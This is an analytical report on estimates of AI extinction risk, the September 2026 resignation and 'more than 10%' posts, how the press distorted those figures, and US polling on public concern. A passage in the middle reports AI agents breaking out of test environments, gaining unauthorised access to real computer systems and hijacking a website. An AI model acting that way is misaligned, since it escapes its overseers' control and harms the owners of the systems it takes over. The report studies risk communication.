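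Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming. He also admits that his questions ask experts to quantify the unknowable, just as p(doom) does, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. He argues that the answers would make the risk easier to think and talk about, but he doesn't claim they would be more accurate. But the answers could easily mislead the public. He expects some alarmingly high plausibility figures, and a reporter may well present "91% plausible" as a 91% chance of disaster.

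### What the experts are disagreeing about

Field designed his 2025 survey of 111 people to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. He had Claude pick out the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with experts, and based the survey's nine statements on the most common ones.

Respondents' answers tended to form two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to believe that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. If Field is right, an expert who says 0.1% and one who says 20% may be imagining different kinds of AI, and the average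 of their estimates would not reflect either expert's view.

The survey can't show how much of the gap in p(doom) this explains, because Field asked about attitudes and not probabilities. The groups that matter most are also poorly sampled. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme through which he ran the survey, and there seem to have been only seven of them, since every average he gives for them matches a whole number of sevenths. Field also found that 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, thought humans could always turn a system off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only 23% of respondents knew the term that well, so the 15% is probably three or four people.

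Respondents agreed more on what researchers should do. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are consistent if concern takes few enough resources to be worthwhile at a low probability, like the safety tests in the threshold example.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to decide for himself how worried to be about extinction from AI. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He later asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what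 he might conclude. He would feel obliged to act if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, an estimate he says some circles don't consider extreme.

Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to people when they first hear about the risk, the next is the usual replies, and above those are replies to the replies. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now says his arguments at the time were basically from the bottom layer. He hopes to persuade readers to take the risk more seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on it.

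He gives one calculation, as part of Tsimerman's case for getting mathematicians involved. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, because 0.1% of about 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. The calculation doesn't need an exact p(doom), but it assumes that the risk is at least 0.1%. It also requires a guess about how much difference mathematicians can make, and there are no data for that either. If they instead cut a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, the expected saving would be 820,000 lives.

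Gowers's experience partly fits Field's suggestion that sceptics become more concerned once they know the literature. But he agreed to join the institute's panel before doing most of the reading, so he must already have thought the risk worth investigating.

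## September 2026: a researcher's 10% reaches the public

By September 2026, people who work on AI had been publishing double-digit estimates of the chance of disaster for more than three years. In the second week of that month, one such estimate became international news. A researcher at Anthropic wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He was replying to a colleague's resignation post, which drew more than 100 million views but contained no probability.

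### The posts and the BBC interview

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The people building AI, he added, earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". (LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows the post with the date 9 September, presumably because it was already past midnight in Britain.)

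Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believed, and he gave a deadline but no probability. Outsiders can check a claim about beliefs more easily than one about extinction. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, about half of the participants saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster. This gives Coxon's claim some support, but not for a deadline as early as his.

His complaint was also narrower than many summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the safety work fake.

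Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post that Newport quotes at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Next Web dates his reply to the day after Coxon's post, while Axios places both on Tuesday. If Coxon posted on Tuesday evening, the two accounts may differ by only hours.

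Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger later said the risk from current models is low, and explains that the 10% was his own view, not an official Anthropic figure. Two other safety researchers at the company backed Coxon without giving a probability. Samuel Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, thought AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, and said more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

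On Wednesday 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he believed AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When Derbyshire repeated this and he confirmed it, she replied, "Wow… oh my God." NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

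Hinton said that nobody can estimate the risk, but he also ruled out 1%. These claims are consistent if he saw, for example, a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 20%. His overall estimate should then be at least 2%, whatever he thought of the other possibilities, though the one-in-ten chance would itself be a guess.

The same day, Coxon told Axios that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the views of his post at over 115 million, and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* later put them at more than 125 million. One person can account for several views on X, so these figures don't measure how many people read the post, though Chen (2026) wrote of more than 100 million people in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The figures also don't measure how many people saw Hubinger's estimate,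 because they are for Coxon's post.

### Why a familiar figure became news

Paul Christiano had given a similar number in April 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported that he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at "maybe" 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure was more than twice Hubinger's minimum, and he was a far more prominent insider than Hubinger.

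Hubinger's post, however, was more specific than Amodei's phrase, which could cover many outcomes and had no deadline. Hubinger wrote about the death of all humans within ten years. He also led the team responsible for preventing it, and he admitted that the team had no plan for superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The 2023 comparison between AI researchers and aircraft engineers had used anonymous survey answers, while this one involved a named person still doing the job.

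Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. This gave business reporters a reason to cover the story and other people a reason to ask about motives. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, whose value could rise if frightening claims made AI look more powerful, or fall if they led to strict regulation. His departure is good evidence that he was not trying to profit from Anthropic's share sale, but it does not show the same about Hubinger, who still worked there.

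The summer's break-ins are another explanation for the alarm. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Chen notes that Anthropic's case was different, because a configuration mistake had given its model internet access and the company said the model had not deliberately escaped. In late August, investigators published details of the OpenAI case, including more than 70,000 messages between the agents involved. The weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website earlier in the year.

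Shapshak (2026), in *AI safety warnings finally heard*, writes that the full extent of the OpenAI hack caused Coxon's resignation. Coxon gave Axios a broader explanation. He said that models were becoming harder to monitor while the companies were under pressure to win, and he cited the break-ins as evidence of the danger. The break-ins were easier for the public to understand than a p(doom), because people could picture what had happened without knowing how anyone had estimated a probability.

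Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings by AI insiders since 2023 and argues that Coxon's succeeded because the public had turned against data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. People already angry about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe that AI companies were reckless with their lives.

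The view counts do not fit Lichtenberg's explanation very well. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, before there was much opposition to data centres, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, just as opinion was turning, drew about one million in its first two days. If public hostility were the main cause, Sharma's warning should have spread further than Leike's. But Leike was more senior, and Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was vaguer, so the comparison can't rule the explanation out.

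He also considers an availability cascade, a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. Something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first can start one. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma. Lichtenberg thinks a cascade would start more easily if the public was already suspicious.

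Earlier episodes suggest that neither a risk estimate nor a break-in was enough by itself to cause the reaction. Christiano's 2023 estimate, which came without any such incidents, did not have the same effect. Neither did the open letter from AI company employees on pacing development in July 2026, after the OpenAI break-in. September combined the break-ins, a dramatic resignation, a risk estimate and a pending share sale. It is unclear from one week which of these the public would have reacted to on its own.

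### Four ways of covering the estimate

Reporters who treated Hubinger's post as a safety alarm mostly supported it with other high estimates. Every estimate in Axios's "AI's extinction debate breaks containment" is 10% or higher, so a reader would not learn that some forecasters put the risk below 1%. The article does point out that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a risk that nobody would accept from a plane or a drug. This helps explain why the same number sounded so different inside and outside the companies.

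IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) goes further and wrongly calls the experts' estimates "different numbers on the same claim". Hubinger and Hinton were discussing extinction within ten years, Amodei's 10–25% was for a catastrophe to civilisation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty applied only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Grouping these estimates made it look as if the experts disagreed only about the size of one risk.

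Other outlets explained how AI might kill people, which Hubinger's post had not done. Los Angeles Times reporters described AI agents attacking water and power supplies or taking over missile launches. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and a botnet that takes over the internet, and quotes Coxon's admission that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". The Axios explainer included a chart of experts' estimates for catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken these for estimates of extinction.

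The suspicion that the warning was marketing took at least three forms. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or a way to sell fear before the share sale. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that such arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit a certain type of person. The Los Angeles Times mentioned cynics who think big AI companies want regulation that keeps out smaller rivals.

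These motives are plausible, but they are little evidence of how large the risk is, and a company could benefit from a sincere warning. Christiano published his 10–20% estimate in 2023 while running a nonprofit research group, so people can arrive at such numbers without shares to sell. Telling investors that the company has no plan for its central safety problem also seems unlikely to raise its share price.

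The fourth group of critics called the estimate unscientific. In a CNN report republished by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Hubinger's estimate fails that test because humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove it wrong.

Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected that designing a deadly virus is only the start, because the materials, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and laws already restrict the supplies. Khlaaf added that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. These are good objections to the idea that a slightly better chatbot could kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that a superintelligent system would find methods nobody has imagined.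 Xing called that claim "handwaving", and sceptics can't test it by examining laboratories or missile silos.

Newport, a computer scientist, disbelieved the forecast and blamed the companies for making it. He does not think agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks companies should stop building agents that work for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. He guessed that Hubinger had these systems in mind, but Hubinger had said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Newport was therefore largely arguing about a different danger.

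None of these sceptics gave a probability of their own. The main coverage offered readers the following:

| Report | Other probabilities | Dissenting voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios, on the extinction debate | Hinton 10–20%, Musk up to 20%, Amodei 25% | none |
| Axios, on how AI could kill | Yampolskiy 99.99%, Musk 20%, Amodei 10–25%, Hinton 10–20% | LeCun, who thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |
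| IBTimes Australia | Hinton 10%, Amodei 10–25%, Yudkowsky near certain | LeCun, who called such figures gut feelings |
| Los Angeles Times | none | unnamed optimists and cynics |
| Gulf News | none | Guerrero-Saade |
| Scripps News | none | Khlaaf, Xing and Herbert Lin of Stanford |

LeCun's comparison is the closest thing to a low estimate, but readers can't use it unless they know the chance of a nuclear holocaust. Reporters could have quoted the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022 or the sceptics' 0.12% from 2023. Khlaaf could hardly have offered a rival number after arguing that such numbers are unscientific. The only figures therefore came from the people most willing to guess, and someone who remembered one number from the week would probably have remembered 10%.

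### How the number changed in retelling

Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that all humans would die in the next decade. Reporters misstated whose estimate it was, the probability, and the time frame at least once each, mostly in headlines and summaries.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped Hubinger's "more than" from its headline. He had given a lower bound, which would fit a private estimate of 11% or 50%, so the headline made him sound less worried than he was. The summary also said the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in his post. NDTV made the opposite change, opening its report by saying that Hinton had called a prediction of more than 10% not unreasonable, when he had said this about 10%.

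Coxon and Hubinger used different periods, which probably made them easy to confuse. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, 2030 at the latest, and Hubinger about the next decade, which runs to September 2036. Hubinger began by calling Coxon correct, so a reader could easily combine his number with Coxon's deadline. That would explain why the Los Angeles Times' summary said "this decade". The summary also attributed the estimate to several researchers. Chen's headline also changed the deadline to 2030.

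Chen's headline also credited Coxon with the 10%, though the article was again correct. At least two other outlets made this mistake in the article itself. L’Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, wrote that Coxon was convinced there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, said that Hinton had broadly agreed with Coxon's estimate of more than 10%. Newsnight's post about the interview may have contributed to the confusion, because it referred only to predictions by "an Anthropic researcher", and Coxon was the one most people had heard of.

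Misattributing the estimate to Coxon changes what it is evidence of. People might expect a high estimate from a man who resigned over safety, whereas Hubinger believed the risk was above 10% and stayed in his job. Some people will think this makes Hubinger more credible and others will think it makes him more culpable, but they can't reach either conclusion if they think the estimate was Coxon's.

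Newport's title presented the forecast as a threat to kill billions of people. He also writes that the companies explicitly describe their tools as weapons, but the posts he quotes do not use that word. Shapshak made the week look more dramatic by placing Sharma's resignation on the same day as Hubinger's post, though Sharma had resigned seven months earlier.

Many reporters repeated the estimate correctly. Fortune (2026) kept the "greater than" and the time frame of the next decade, and so did Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report from November that relied on Business Insider. The mistakes therefore don't show how often the press got the number wrong. Still, some reports dropped important details within two days, even though the post was short and any reporter could open and copy it.

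### Christiano's estimates from September to November

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He wrote in his statement that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He also wrote that he expects humans to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

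Inc. Russia, a business news site, later reported that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Mint quotes his statement at length without either percentage, so the evidence for them is weaker than for Hubinger's post. The numbers he gave in November, at a series of talks in Toronto called the Hinton Lectures, were higher:

| Date | Outcome | Period | Christiano's probability |
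| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | AI takeover with many or most people dead | not stated | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | catastrophic loss of control | one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | catastrophic loss of control | three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | about 10% |
| November 2026 | AI misalignment prevents people from living normally | one year | about 20% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies do not take proactive steps | three years | near 50% |

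Christiano's three-year estimate more than triples in the table in two months, but some of the apparent increase may come from a condition on the later figure. The 50% applies only if companies go on as they are, while Inc. Russia reports the 15% without that condition. Suppose he thought there was a 30% chance that companies would take no precautions, a 50% risk of takeover if so, and no risk otherwise. His overall estimate would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, so he could hold both estimates at once. That can't be his whole view, because Christiano and Wiblin report that he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

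His 20% and 10% estimates for the coming year are also consistent. According to Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report, he gave three reasons why people might be unable to live normally: they could be dead, enslaved, or suffering the side effects of a conflict with AI. The last does not require a takeover. In its headline, Dir.bg warned only that people could be dead or enslaved within a year.

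Reporters made another of Christiano's remarks stronger when they translated it. Dir.bg reported him saying that an AI accident would be the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Antena 3 told readers in its headline that they would most likely die in such an accident. If someone has a 30% chance of dying because of AI and at most a 25% chance of dying from any other single cause, AI is their most likely cause of death, but they still have a 70% chance of dying of something else.

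Some of the reaction concerned his job. Dir.bg relayed criticism from the website Futurism, which argued that researchers who believe their own industry could end humanity should do much more to stop it. Christiano had said that joining OpenAI's board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Antena 3 quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus as the sceptic, again without a numerical estimate. He thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term.

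### Irving's 50% and Hinton's defence of guessing

Geoffrey Irving put the chance of superintelligence killing everyone at about 50%, the midpoint of his earlier range of 10–90%. This is a far more alarming claim than Christiano's 50%, which was for a takeover and was conditional. Irving thought the outcome would depend mainly on what people do over the next few years to a decade. Glavred reports that he did not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity's fate was settled.

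Irving therefore expects no decisive evidence in advance. Forecasters usually become more certain as an event approaches, as the vCJD researchers did when deaths began to fall. If Irving is right, governments will have to choose while a well-informed person could still put the risk almost anywhere between 10% and 90%.

In the autumn, Hinton told Newsnight that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. If someone's estimate stays at 10% while the period shortens from 30 years to 10, their estimate of the yearly risk triples.

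In September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton by name for his predictions. He said the number was not based on science or research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, a Chinese account of Hinton's interview with the Guardian, reports his reply in October. Hinton said Huang was wrong and put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next few decades at 10–20%.

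The Guardian figure is hard to reconcile with his BBC answer unless he expects the danger to come early. A 10% risk in each of three decades would compound to about 27%, not 10–20%. DoNews says his estimate had risen from 10% in 2023, but Lichtenberg says he already gave 10–20% that year, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind.

Hinton would probably not be troubled by the inconsistency. He told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a fair defence against Huang, who was criticising the number as a scientific forecast, but Hinton concedes part of Huang's point by making it. If Hinton chose 10% because it sounds serious, an official can't use it to decide on a measure that is worthwhile at 5% but not at 1%.

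## Public concern from 2023 to 2026: polls and experiments

Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views in September 2026, but view counts don't measure whether people became more worried about AI. To measure that, pollsters have to ask similar groups of people the same question before and after the post. Few have done this. The polling company YouGov has the longest record of asking whether AI could cause human extinction.

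### YouGov's question on the end of the human race

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, "if at all", about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who say they are very or somewhat concerned.

| Dates | Sample | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
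| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

YouGov started the series just after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI research. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) shows that the share of people concerned was slightly lower that November. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, a summary of a later YouGov survey, shows the lowest share at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) reported a rise between March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) shows the share almost back at its starting level.

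A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about four points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The ten-point fall to the end of 2024 and the nine-point rise after it are therefore too large to be sampling noise. The differences between 43%, 45% and 46% could easily be chance. About as many Americans were concerned five months before the September alarm as in spring 2023.

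Nobody has shown why concern dipped. AI kept improving throughout 2024, so people can't simply have been reacting to its capabilities. The most often quoted figure from AI Impacts' survey of researchers dropped from 10% to 5% in January 2024, which might have contributed, but concern may have dipped just because ChatGPT had become familiar and nothing terrible had happened.

General opinion of AI followed a similar path. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In YouGov's surveys, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Worry about extinction seems to rise and fall with negative views of AI in general, which suggests that people are not mainly responding to estimates of extinction risk.

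YouGov did find a change in the share of people who were not concerned, which fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in spring 2026. The share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18% over the same period. Some people who were previously unconcerned may have become unsure. However, the 2026 question came at the end of a long survey, when tired respondents may be quicker to choose "not sure".

YouGov also checked whether the design of its first April 2023 poll had made people more likely to express concern. In that poll, the extinction question came right after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the other one later in the survey. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction from AI was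 impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

The 46% looks less remarkable alongside the rest of the list, though. About two-thirds of people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, slightly more than half about a pandemic or climate change, and a quarter about an alien invasion. Some people will evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any catastrophe a survey mentions.

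Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Before the second poll mentioned any cause, only 43% were concerned about human extinction, even though that includes extinction by AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that the figure was 41% in March 2026, when the question said "a technology" instead of "AI". Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but they are in the same direction as the inconsistency in AI researchers' answers about loss of control.

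These answers can't be converted into probabilities either. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% might be very concerned, because extinction would kill everyone, or not very concerned, because it's unlikely.

### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Even with only 250 liberals in the sample, the margin of error for that group would be six or seven points, so chance can't explain a rise of 19. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, their shift would add nearly five points to the national figure.

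The comparison starts in 2023, so it can't show how much of the rise came after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. A gap between Democrats and Republicans had opened before the posts. On the March question about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. A few weeks later, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society.

Democrats have also become more worried about harms unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Estimates of extinction risk have no bearing on AI's environmental effects, so the likelier explanation is that Democrats have soured on AI as a whole, perhaps partly because President Trump has promoted it.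 If high estimates of extinction risk persuaded anyone, they persuaded people who were already turning against AI and did not change conservatives' views.

Polls differ on whether concern about AI follows political lines. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, though that measure combined 16 worries, so there could still be a gap on one of them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that views don't closely follow age or partisanship. But in a poll for the Economist a few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

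The gap between left and right depends on which answer is counted. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down a Politico poll by how people voted in 2024. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but another 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk.

### The polls of autumn 2026

At least five pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in the weeks after the alarm. YouGov did so twice, for CBS News and for the Economist. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports those of the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian report, has the fullest set of answers to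 Politico's question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that poll's results. Its dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a report in a partisan outlet.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults (±2.2) | risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very low, 7% none, 15% don't know |
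| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults (±2.5) | AI models harming people on their own | most people worry about this |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults (±3) | AI's current effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | US adults | seriousness of AI risks | "very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
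| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults (±3.5) | future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | published 8 October | US adults | pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% in September is not a reliable measure of how much concern changed. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is a weaker claim than the one in YouGov's question, that AI would end the human race. Nearly all of Quinnipiac's respondents also chose a side, while 18% of YouGov's were not sure. If those unsure people had split in the same proportions as everyone else, YouGov's figure would have been 54%. The wording probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, but finding out how much would require asking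 the same people both questions.

The Politico result was reported as "63% fear AI could end humanity", a figure that counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Politico itself wrote that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day. But people who see a very low risk also think it could happen, and including them raises the figure to 78%. The share who expect it to happen is 17%. Interfax went furthest, writing in a subheading that more than half of Americans were certain it would happen. The poll's answer options gave no deadline or probability, so nobody knows whether someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% would have called that risk moderate or significant.

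Public First polled Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the US, and Americans were more worried than average. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk. Greater exposure to Hubinger and Coxon's warnings could explain Americans' greater worry, since both work or worked for American companies and American politicians argued over the warnings. Without an earlier poll of the same countries, however, it is just as possible that Americans were already more worried before the warnings.

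### How much support there is for slowing down

Support for slowing AI development also varies with the answer choices. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause because AI is advanced enough and a pause would reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, 55% said good and 13% said bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while another 47% chose slowing down, for a total of 77%. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slow development.

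CBS News reports that very few people want to stop AI completely. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 30% chose a halt, because that halt could end once the safety checks were done. A politician could quote either result accurately, but the two could give audiences opposite ideas of what the public wants.

Most people in the CBS News poll thought the US must develop AI faster than China, yet most also wanted development to slow down. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. Trump's voters are more divided. Irtafax reports that nearly half think the US should keep its lead in AI even if that means taking risks, although 44% supported the pause.

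These results are not directly comparable with those of 2023. In YouGov's first April 2023 poll, 69% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. Politico's 48% supported a pause with no end date, which is a much larger request, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell.

### Before and after the September alarm

Reuters/Ipsos is one of the few pollsters that asked the same question shortly before and after the alarm. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. Even if opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would differ by three points or more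 about one time in six.

The result is consistent with anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise in concern, so it doesn't rule out a small increase, though it does rule out a jump of ten or fifteen points.

Quinnipiac found a similar pattern when it repeated a question from March. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Opinion was already poor in March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described views of AI as souring even as more people used it.

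Other apparent reactions to the alarm also have precedents. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in May 2026, four months before most of them can have heard of Hubinger. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%, but the two pollsters use different samples and methods, so the lower figure doesn't mean that worry had eased. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that worry about AI was still rising among young adults in June.

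There is some evidence for a bigger change. The title of YouGov's article on the Economist poll describes concerns as "rising quickly", so answers to some of its repeated questions presumably changed more than answers to those asked by Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac. Neither Reuters/Ipsos nor Quinnipiac had asked about extinction both before and after, and beliefs about extinction are the ones that an estimate of extinction would be most likely to change.

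Even a clear rise in concern wouldn't have shown what caused it. By the time Public First began interviewing on 13 September, the break-ins had happened, Coxon had resigned, and Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown, but it did not ask whether people had heard the 10% estimate.

### Many people expect extinction but few make it a priority

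People can be very worried about an issue without ranking it among the most important. In late May and early June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters. The magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

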